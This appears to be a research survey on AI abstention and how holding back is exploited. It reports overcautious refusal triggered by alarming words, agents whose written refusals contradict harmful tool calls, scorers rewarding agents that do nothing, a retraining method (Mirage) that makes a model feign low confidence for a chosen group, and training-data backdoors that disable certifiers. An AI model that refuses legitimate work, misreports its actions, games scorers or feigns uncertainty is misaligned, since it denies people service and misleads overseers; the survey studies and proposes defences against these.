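A model that abstains more after training may have learned to detect when it lacks the information it needs. It may instead have learned to react to surface signs, such as an alarming word or a familiar kind of trick question, or to abstain more often whatever the input. All three can produce the same score on the training subject, but only the first should carry over well to new situations.

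An evaluator can test whether an agent holds back because the target is uncertain or because something looks alarming by varying the two separately. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to delete a test database. Only one database fits the request in half of the cases, and two fit in the other half. In half of each group, the database names contain "prod", which suggests the live system, although the records clearly show that every candidate is a test copy.

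| Case | Agent that weighs the evidence | Agent that reacts to signs | Reluctant agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain name, one fits | Acts | Acts | Often holds |
| "Prod" in the name, one fits | Acts | Holds | Often holds |
| Plain names, two fit | Holds | Acts | Often holds |
| "Prod" in the names, two fit | Holds | Holds | Often holds |

Real agents will respond to both the number of candidates and the name. If an agent holds on 10%, 60%, 25% and 75% of these cases, in that order, a second candidate raises holding by 15 points and an alarming name raises it by 50, so the agent reacts mostly to names. The evaluator should run the test before and after training, because only the change between the two runs can be attributed to the training.

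The evaluator can also test whether the agent's restraint depends on what it knows by giving it the missing fact, such as a note from the engineer naming the database, and changing nothing else. An agent that held back because it lacked that fact should now act. For factual questions, the evaluator can compare two models that know different things, since each should decline the questions it would itself get wrong.

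Nobody has run this whole test on the models above, but some results give partial evidence. Trust-Align 3B seems mostly to have learned to answer less often. The model it was built from scored 43.2% on the 395 answerable questions that Trust-Align 3B declined, and about 57% on the other 305. The declined questions were a little harder, but the original model still got many of them right.

Abstain-R1 trained its model to spot defective questions but did little to teach it to recognize its own limits. On a solvable problem, "I don't know" lost a point and a wrong answer lost nothing, so a model that was sure a solution existed but couldn't find it did better to guess. Spotting defective questions is useful, but it won't stop an agent from guessing when an answer exists and the agent doesn't have it.

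The reversed incidents in Serdar and Mertayak's test suggest that alarming signs can also make an agent hold back, although that test's labels are disputed. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) separated such signs more carefully by replacing or removing the topic (such as a controlled drug), the operation (how to make it) or the demand for detail in 147 harmful requests. The agent could fetch a relevant web page.

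Across seven small open models, changing the operation shifted the rate of tool calls by 19 points on average, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the detail. What the user wanted done therefore mattered more than the alarming topic. The effect of the operation varied widely between models, from 40 points in Llama 3.2 3B to 6 points in the wrong direction in Mistral 7B.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have an internal signal that a problem can't be solved but still fail to abstain. If so, training only has to connect that signal to the decision to hold back. So far, learned restraint mostly hasn't carried over widely, though one might expect it to if the model already has the signal it needs.

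### Tracing abstention to training examples

Another approach is to find the training examples that produced the behaviour. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, did this for four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how a behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. For an example z, the score is

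I(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z).

f measures how likely the model is to give abstaining replies to 300 chosen questions, L(z) is the training loss on example z, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and H describes the curvature of the total training loss. A positive score predicts that giving z more weight in training will increase abstention.

In one high-scoring example, the reply declined to give the social security number of Alice from Wonderland because she is fictional. In one low-scoring example, the reply confidently compared two pieces of music when asked whether they were similar "or not something you know".

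Luo and colleagues then changed 2.5% of the training examples and trained the models again. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and erratic effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the replies in those examples worked much better. The models abstained more when the new replies were abstentions and less when they were answers, and both effects were larger than those from rewriting random examples. For a developer who wants more restraint, correcting a few confident replies may therefore work better than filtering the data.

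The gains were also narrow. The 300 questions mainly covered two of the six reasons for abstaining in AbstentionBench, unknown answers and false assumptions, and abstention rose most for those two. It rose much less for matters of opinion and missing context. Rewriting random examples had a smaller but more even effect across the reasons. Precision didn't fall much, which should reassure developers who worry about making a model reluctant in general. But they can't count on teaching two reasons for doubt to cover the rest.

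The same method did more harm when used to increase refusals of dangerous requests. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the score for handling harmful jailbreak prompts rose from 0.79 to 0.88, but the score on XSTest, whose harmless prompts sound dangerous, fell from 0.52 to 0.25. The model seems to have learned to react to surface signs of danger, though it hadn't simply begun to refuse everything, since its score on another set of benign prompts rose from 0.64 to 0.76.

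### From answers to actions

The direct evidence on whether learned restraint carries over concerns harmful requests, not uncertain targets. Nawal and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful tasks in text, without tools, then measured whether the models still called a web tool for such tasks. Unsafe calls fell in the three combinations of model and training method where the model could still use the tool for harmless requests, so training on text alone can change how a model uses tools. The effect was partial, and each result comes from a single training run. The tool could also only read a page, so no call changed anything outside the agent.

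The models' words also did not always match their actions. They wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of their harmful tool calls, a mismatch that Liu and colleagues also found in some agents. Mistral 7B showed the reverse pattern, calling the tool for only 7.8% of harmful requests but giving a harmful answer without the tool to 59.5% of them.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gives less direct evidence, because it compares existing models and trains none. Each harmful request has one version for ordinary chat and matched versions for an agent with tools that can, for example, wire money or change a grade. Of the requests a model refused in chat, the third column below gives the share that led to an unsafe call once the model had tools. The last two columns break this share down by the instructions the model received.

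| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after refusing in chat | Neutral instructions | Safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Command R looks safest because it was reluctant to use tools, even on harmless requests. It called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The tool versions named specific tools as well as making them available, so the wording may explain part of the gap.

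Gupta and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models and found a pattern of activity linked to refusal. Unsafe calls were more likely when this pattern was weaker. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using a tool at all rather than by leading it to make a safer call. Strengthening the pattern enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also suppressed harmless tool use or damaged the output. Strengthening it therefore seems to increase general reluctance more than it improves judgement about particular actions.

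For ambiguous cases, even this evidence is indirect, because the request is harmless and the agent has to discover that the target is uncertain. None of these studies trains a model to say "I don't know" and then counts how often it deletes the wrong thing. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether Abstain-R1's behaviour carries over to settings where the model uses tools.

This would be fairly simple to test directly. A developer could train a model only on questions and run it on paired agent tasks before and after the training, logging every commit action. Liu and colleagues' tasks would suit this. One of their measures counts correct abstentions only in pairs where the agent also completed the version that called for acting, so an agent gets no credit for holding back on a job it couldn't have done. The developer would still need to report how many tasks the agent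 completed, because a model that declines most tasks after training could score well on the few pairs that still count.

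## How the option of not acting is exploited

People can exploit an agent's willingness to hold even if its judgement is good in both familiar and unfamiliar cases. While the agent waits or hands a case over, an applicant goes without a loan, a suspected fraudster keeps selling and a reviewer's queue grows. Anyone who prefers one of these outcomes to a decision has a reason to make the agent unsure, or to make it look unsure. Developers can also gain from holds, because an agent that does nothing makes few visible mistakes.

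### A lender that pretends to be unsure

Suppose a bank's model assesses loan applications and sends every case below a set confidence level to a slow manual review. The bank doesn't want to lend to a particular group, but refusing its members openly could attract a regulator's attention. It could instead make the model report low confidence for these applicants. They would face extra paperwork and delay, many would give up, and the bank would record few refusals.

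*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is practical. Its method, Mirage, retrains a model to report low confidence for a chosen group while still giving the right answers. The model stays useful to the bank, and an auditor who checks only its accuracy finds nothing wrong. In the table, calibration errors are in percentage points, and arrows show the change from before to after the tampering.

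| What the model predicts | Group made uncertain | Share of cases | Accuracy | Average calibration error | Error in the targeted confidence band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under-35s with low credit scores who want a home improvement loan | 2.2% | 91.7% → 91.8% | 0.9 → 2.9 | 11.4 |
| Income above $50,000 | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.0% → 84.9% | 1.1 → 2.3 | 9.2 |
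| Age from a photograph | White men | 22.9% | 56.9% → 57.0% | 6.7 → 17.3 | 32.9 |

Confidential Guardian, the audit that Rabanser and colleagues propose, checks whether a model reports less confidence than its accuracy warrants. The auditor runs the model on reference cases with known answers, groups them by reported confidence, and compares each group's confidence with the share of answers that were right. If the model is right far more than 60% of the time when it reports 60% confidence, its reported confidence is too low.

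The bank won't want to hand over its model, and the auditor can't trust confidence figures the bank could have made up. So the audit uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The bank commits to one model, then proves that the figures came from it and that the error in every band is below an agreed limit.

An auditor needs to check each band because a small group barely affects the average. No real model is perfectly calibrated, so Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an average error of 1 to 3 points. With a limit of 3 points, the tampered loan and income models would both pass, but the untampered photograph model would fail.

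The audit has several limits:

- The reference cases must include enough people from the targeted group, so the auditor needs some idea of whom the bank might target.
- Milder tampering is harder to detect. In the loan data, the mildest version reduced the error in the targeted band from 11 points to 4. It is also less useful to the bank, because the group's confidence scores then overlap much more with everyone else's.
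- Miscalibration can be innocent, so a failed audit is a reason to investigate and doesn't prove intent.
- Large models take a long time to audit. At the speeds that Rabanser and colleagues report, 9,000 loan cases would take about an hour on a laptop, but 4,741 photographs would take 18 days.

Loan decisions are also hard to audit. Nobody knows whether an applicant would have repaid a loan that was never granted, so the records may lack the people whom the bank has been putting off. And if the bank stopped collecting useful information about a group, its model's uncertainty about them would be real, and the model could pass the audit.

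### Uncertainty under UK discrimination law

A rule of holding back whenever a model is unsure can disadvantage some groups, and the law can apply even if nobody intended this. *Unequal Uncertainty* analyses "selective abstention" under the UK's Equality Act 2010. In selective abstention, a loan officer, for example, sees the model's prediction only when the model is confident, and decides the other cases alone.

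Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. According to the article, an uncertainty threshold is unlikely to qualify, because uncertainty depends on many things besides group membership, including data quality. A bank that deliberately used Mirage against a protected group would be far more vulnerable to a claim of direct discrimination, because the characteristic would be the reason for the treatment.

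Indirect discrimination is the more likely claim against an ordinary threshold. It occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and isn't a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The article argues that a slower and less consistent process is enough of a disadvantage. The bank could reply that it is trying to avoid errors, but it would need evidence that officers make fewer errors on these cases without the model. It would also have to explain why it didn't recalibrate the model or set separate thresholds for different groups.

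The article's preferred alternative is selective friction, in which the officer sees every prediction and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones. Everyone goes through the same process, and the officer loses no information. This is easier to defend legally, but it may not lead to better decisions. The article cites research in which most human overrides of a model were no better than random or favoured people who were already advantaged. An officer could also use the flag as an excuse to refuse someone the model would have accepted. The article therefore calls for a log that records the model's uncertainty, whether the officer agreed with the prediction, and why.

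A company can also exploit the presence of a human reviewer. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives people certain rights, including the right to contest a decision, when the decision involved no "meaningful human involvement". A bank that adds a reviewer who approves everything might avoid these safeguards, at least until the government or the courts settle what "meaningful" requires. Public bodies have a further duty to look for discrimination. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to check facial recognition software for bias, without requiring proof that the software was biased. Private lenders have no equivalent duty, so a regulator may have to demand an audit for bias.

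### People who blur their own case

Holding can deter people from misrepresenting themselves if a hold gives them nothing. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) models applicants who want a "yes" and can make themselves look better than they are. Larger misrepresentations take more effort. Each applicant's true quality is equally likely to be any number between −2 and 2, and anyone above 0 is qualified.

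Suppose it isn't worth the effort for applicants to change how they appear by more than 1. If the system accepts everyone who appears to be at 0 or above, all applicants between −1 and 0 misrepresent themselves and get in, so 25% of decisions are wrong. Now suppose the system abstains on anyone who appears to be between −1 and 1. Unqualified applicants don't try to reach 1 because it isn't worth the effort, so the system makes no errors and abstains on 25% of applicants. But qualified applicants between 0 and 1 now have to exaggerate to be accepted.

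Abstention can increase misrepresentation when applicants can easily change how they appear. When a change of up to 3.5 is worthwhile to them, the best abstention rule in this model roughly doubles the total amount of misrepresentation by unqualified applicants. Fewer of them try, but those who do must change their appearance more. Alkarmi and colleagues prove that a system with the best abstention rule still never does worse overall than one that can't abstain.

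The deterrent depends on applicants gaining nothing from a hold. A fraudster on an online marketplace does gain from one, because they can keep selling during it. The following game, with invented numbers, shows the effect of this difference.

Suppose the marketplace has 1,000 sellers, of whom 100 are fraudsters, and can suspend as many as it likes. The agent always recognises a clear case of either kind, but it can't judge a blurred one. All the fraudsters blur their records. So do 5% of the 900 honest sellers, or 45 people, by accident, perhaps because they recently moved or sell unusual goods. The probability that a blurred seller is a fraudster is

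0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.10 / 0.145 ≈ 0.69.

If suspending a fraudster gains 1 point and suspending an honest seller loses 1, the threshold is 50%, so the agent should suspend every blurred seller. This scores 100 − 45 = 55, whereas holding on all of them scores 0. But 45 honest people lose their income because of an accident in their records. If wrongly suspending someone loses 3 points, which may better reflect the harm, the threshold rises to 75%. Suspending them all then scores −35, so the agent should hold.

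The 69% figure also depends on how the fraudsters behave. Once they learn that the agent suspends every blurred seller, they stop blurring because it no longer protects them. The agent still catches them as clear cases, but the only blurred sellers left are honest, so the probability that a blurred seller is a fraudster falls from 69% to 0. An agent that notices this will start holding back on blurred cases again, and blurring will work again. If the agent always updates its estimate from last month's data, it could switch back and forth indefinitely.

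The marketplace can break this cycle by committing to review a random share of blurred cases. Suppose a fraudster gains 1 point by staying on the site and uses 0.2 points of effort to blur a case. If the marketplace reviews a share r of blurred cases and its reviews are always accurate, the fraudster gains 1 − r − 0.2 points on average by blurring, so blurring leads to a loss when r is above 80%. If a fraudster caught blurring also loses a deposit worth 1 point, the average gain falls to 0.8 − 2r, and the threshold drops to 40%. In the table, each review uses 0.2 points of staff time.

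| Policy for blurred cases | Fraudsters who blur | Fraudsters suspended | Honest sellers suspended | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold on all | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suspend all, before fraudsters adapt | 100 | 100 | 45 | 55 |
| Suspend all, after they adapt | 0 | 100 | 45 | 55 |
| Review just over 80% | 0 | 100 | 0 | about 93 |
| Review just over 40%, with a deposit at stake | 0 | 100 | 0 | about 96 |

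Random review therefore does much better than either holding off on everyone or suspending everyone, but the company has to keep it up. Once the fraudsters have adapted, every review finds an honest seller, so the reviews look like a waste of money. If the company stops them, the fraudsters will start blurring their records again. The company should also take the deposit only when a review shows that the seller falsified something on purpose, because charging for every blurred record would punish the 45 honest sellers too.

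Attackers can also benefit when a model holds back for reasons they did not cause. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in which people defended computer systems, and found that models refused to help in 12.2% of them. The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent prompts without such words. Defenders need these words to describe an attack, so a model that reacts to them may refuse when its help matters most.

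### People who flood the reviewers

The review policy works only if reviewers have time to examine cases properly, and an outsider can use up that time. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) studied systems that answer only when software can prove that slightly altering the input would not change the answer. Otherwise, the system abstains and passes the case to a fallback, often a person. An attacker who tampered with 1% of the training data could later make the proofs fail on demand. In the worst case, the share of answers with a proof fell by 95 percentage points. The existing defences that Lorenz and colleagues adapted had little or no effect.

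An attack like this leaves the operator to choose between a careful fallback, which is so slow that many people can't use the service, and a quick one, which keeps the service running but makes more mistakes.

Flooding can also happen without access to the model or bad intent. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) distinguishes a surge in the number of requests from a surge in their complexity. AI agents can cause the first by helping people find services they qualify for, and the second by writing longer complaints for them. Limiting how many requests each person may send is unlikely to help with a surge in complexity.

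Even a moderate surge in doubtful cases can do a lot of damage. Suppose a team can review 50 cases a day and usually receives 40. If someone adds 20 doubtful cases a day, the backlog grows by 10 a day, and after a month a new case waits six days. A suspected fraudster who is allowed to stay on the site until someone reviews their case gains those six days.

Too many cases can also make reviewers careless, as with permission prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this fatigue but doesn't test it on people. Even a small loss of attention could matter a lot. In a simulation in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), handing over doubtful cases raised accuracy from 92.7% to 93.6% when the reviewer was right 95% of the time, but lowered it to 91.3% when the reviewer was right 90% of the time.

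An agent should therefore consider the reviewers' workload when it decides whether to hand over. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats the loss from handing over as dependent on the state of the queue. In the earlier database example, handing over was better than abstaining only if consulting the administrator lost less than 0.6 points. If an attacker floods the queue and pushes the loss above 0.6, a sensible agent will abstain, which may be what the attacker wants. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) points out that an expert who receives cases could also profit from an attack that sends them more work.

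Hiring more reviewers helps for a while. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proves that if the workload grows at a compound rate and capacity grows only linearly, the workload eventually exceeds capacity. Suppose the team's 40 cases a day grow by 10% a month. The workload passes the team's limit of 50 in the third month. Doubling the team delays this to the tenth month, and each further doubling adds only about seven months. If the team doubles once and the growth rate is also halved, the overload comes in month 19. The paper therefore favours limits on submissions and caps on what reaches each reviewer.

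*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a team's maximum load in advance. When the team exceeds it, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. The company can also slip known errors into the queue to see whether reviewers still catch them. These precautions are sensible, but slowing everything down also delays honest people, so an attacker who only wants to cause delay still partly succeeds.

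### Deadlines with a stated default

A deadline limits how long anyone can benefit from a hold, but the company has to decide what happens when the deadline passes. The bank could treat an application that is still undecided after 30 days as a refusal, with written reasons and a right of appeal. The applicant would still have no loan, but the refusal would appear in the bank's figures, where a regulator could see it. This would remove much of the advantage of pretending to be unsure.

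The choice is harder for the marketplace. If a seller with unclear records stays on the site when time runs out, fraudsters gain by making their records unclear and overloading the reviewers. If the seller is automatically suspended, a dishonest rival could send in vague reports and wait. It would be better to let the seller keep trading but hold back their payments until the review, since the company can release the money later. In general, the default should be an outcome that whoever can cause the delay doesn't want, and it should preferably be reversible. For a permanent deletion, the default should still be to delete nothing, because an engineer's failure to reply isn't approval.

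Randomly checking held cases can reveal problems that a deadline doesn't. The bank could approve a small random share of the applicants its model is unsure about and see how many repay. If the model's reported confidence that these people will repay is 60% and 47 of the first 50 do, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The bank would lose money on some of these loans, and a dishonest bank wouldn't volunteer, so a regulator would have to require the check and choose the applicants itself.

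### Scores earned by doing nothing

An agent can also score well on a badly designed test by doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports this flaw in τ-bench, which tests customer service agents for a simulated airline and shop. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-changeable ticket. The agent should recognise this and refuse, but the test mostly checks whether the database ends up in the right state. An agent that returns empty responses leaves the database unchanged, so it passes these tasks.

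Impossible tasks make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the shop set. The empty agent therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. Zhu and colleagues found a similar flaw in WebArena, a test of agents that use websites. Its language model judge accepted an empty reply to questions that had no answer.

Benchmark scorers can still give credit to an agent that produced nothing. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) applied τ-bench's official scorer to an empty run, which still passed 5 of the 115 shop tasks. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that read a book chapter, wrote no summary and received full credit. The paper attributes the credit to a fault in the scorer and found no sign that the agent was trying to exploit it.

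Training can reinforce the exploit even if nobody intends it. Suppose a developer trains an agent on tasks like the airline set, and at first the agent completes 20% of the possible tasks and correctly refuses half of the impossible ones. It scores 0.62 × 0.20 + 0.38 × 0.50, or about 0.31 per task, while doing nothing scores 0.38. Training would therefore push it towards doing nothing. Correct scoring can also lead a model to abstain constantly, as the experiments with the three-way reward showed, but here the scorer counts doing nothing as success.

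One defence is to score agents relative to an idle one. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) replaces each missing answer with an uninformative one, so an agent that delivers nothing scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. On that scale, the GPT-4o agent's 35% on the airline tasks, where an idle agent gets 38%, becomes (35 − 38)/(100 − 38), or about −5%. The negative score makes it obvious that the agent did worse than doing nothing, but the scale still doesn't distinguish an agent that explains why a ticket can't be changed from one that ignores the customer. A paired test that also requires the explanation would distinguish them.

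Penalising inaction everywhere would be a mistake, because many tests already penalise it too heavily. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a finding that graders of web agents give a zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. They also want agents to log each pause. An auditor could compare the log with the tool calls to catch agents that falsely claim to have held back.

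### Declining hard cases to protect an accuracy figure

A developer can raise an agent's accuracy figure without improving the agent by raising its threshold. In the earlier set of 1,000 deletion requests, the agent was right 90% of the time when it acted on all of them and 99% of the time when it acted only on the 400 where it was most confident. A developer who advertises the 99% figure should also say that the agent leaves 60% of the requests to someone else.

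Reporting coverage beside accuracy exposes this, but it doesn't show what happens to the held cases. *READY or Not* (2026) makes this point and evaluates the agent and its human reviewers as one system, including the cost of review. Alone, the agent would have made 100 errors, 96 of them on the 600 cases it held. If the reviewers get 5% of those cases wrong, the whole system makes 34 errors. If they are overworked and get 15% wrong, it makes 94, and the company has paid for 600 reviews to avoid six errors.

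A developer can also manipulate coverage by adding easy requests to the test. If an agent acts on 40% of 1,000 requests and gets 1% of those wrong, adding 1,000 trivial requests that it always gets right would raise its coverage to 70% and cut its error rate to about 0.3%, without changing how it handles the original 1,000. Companies should therefore compare agents on the same set of cases, chosen by someone other than the developer.
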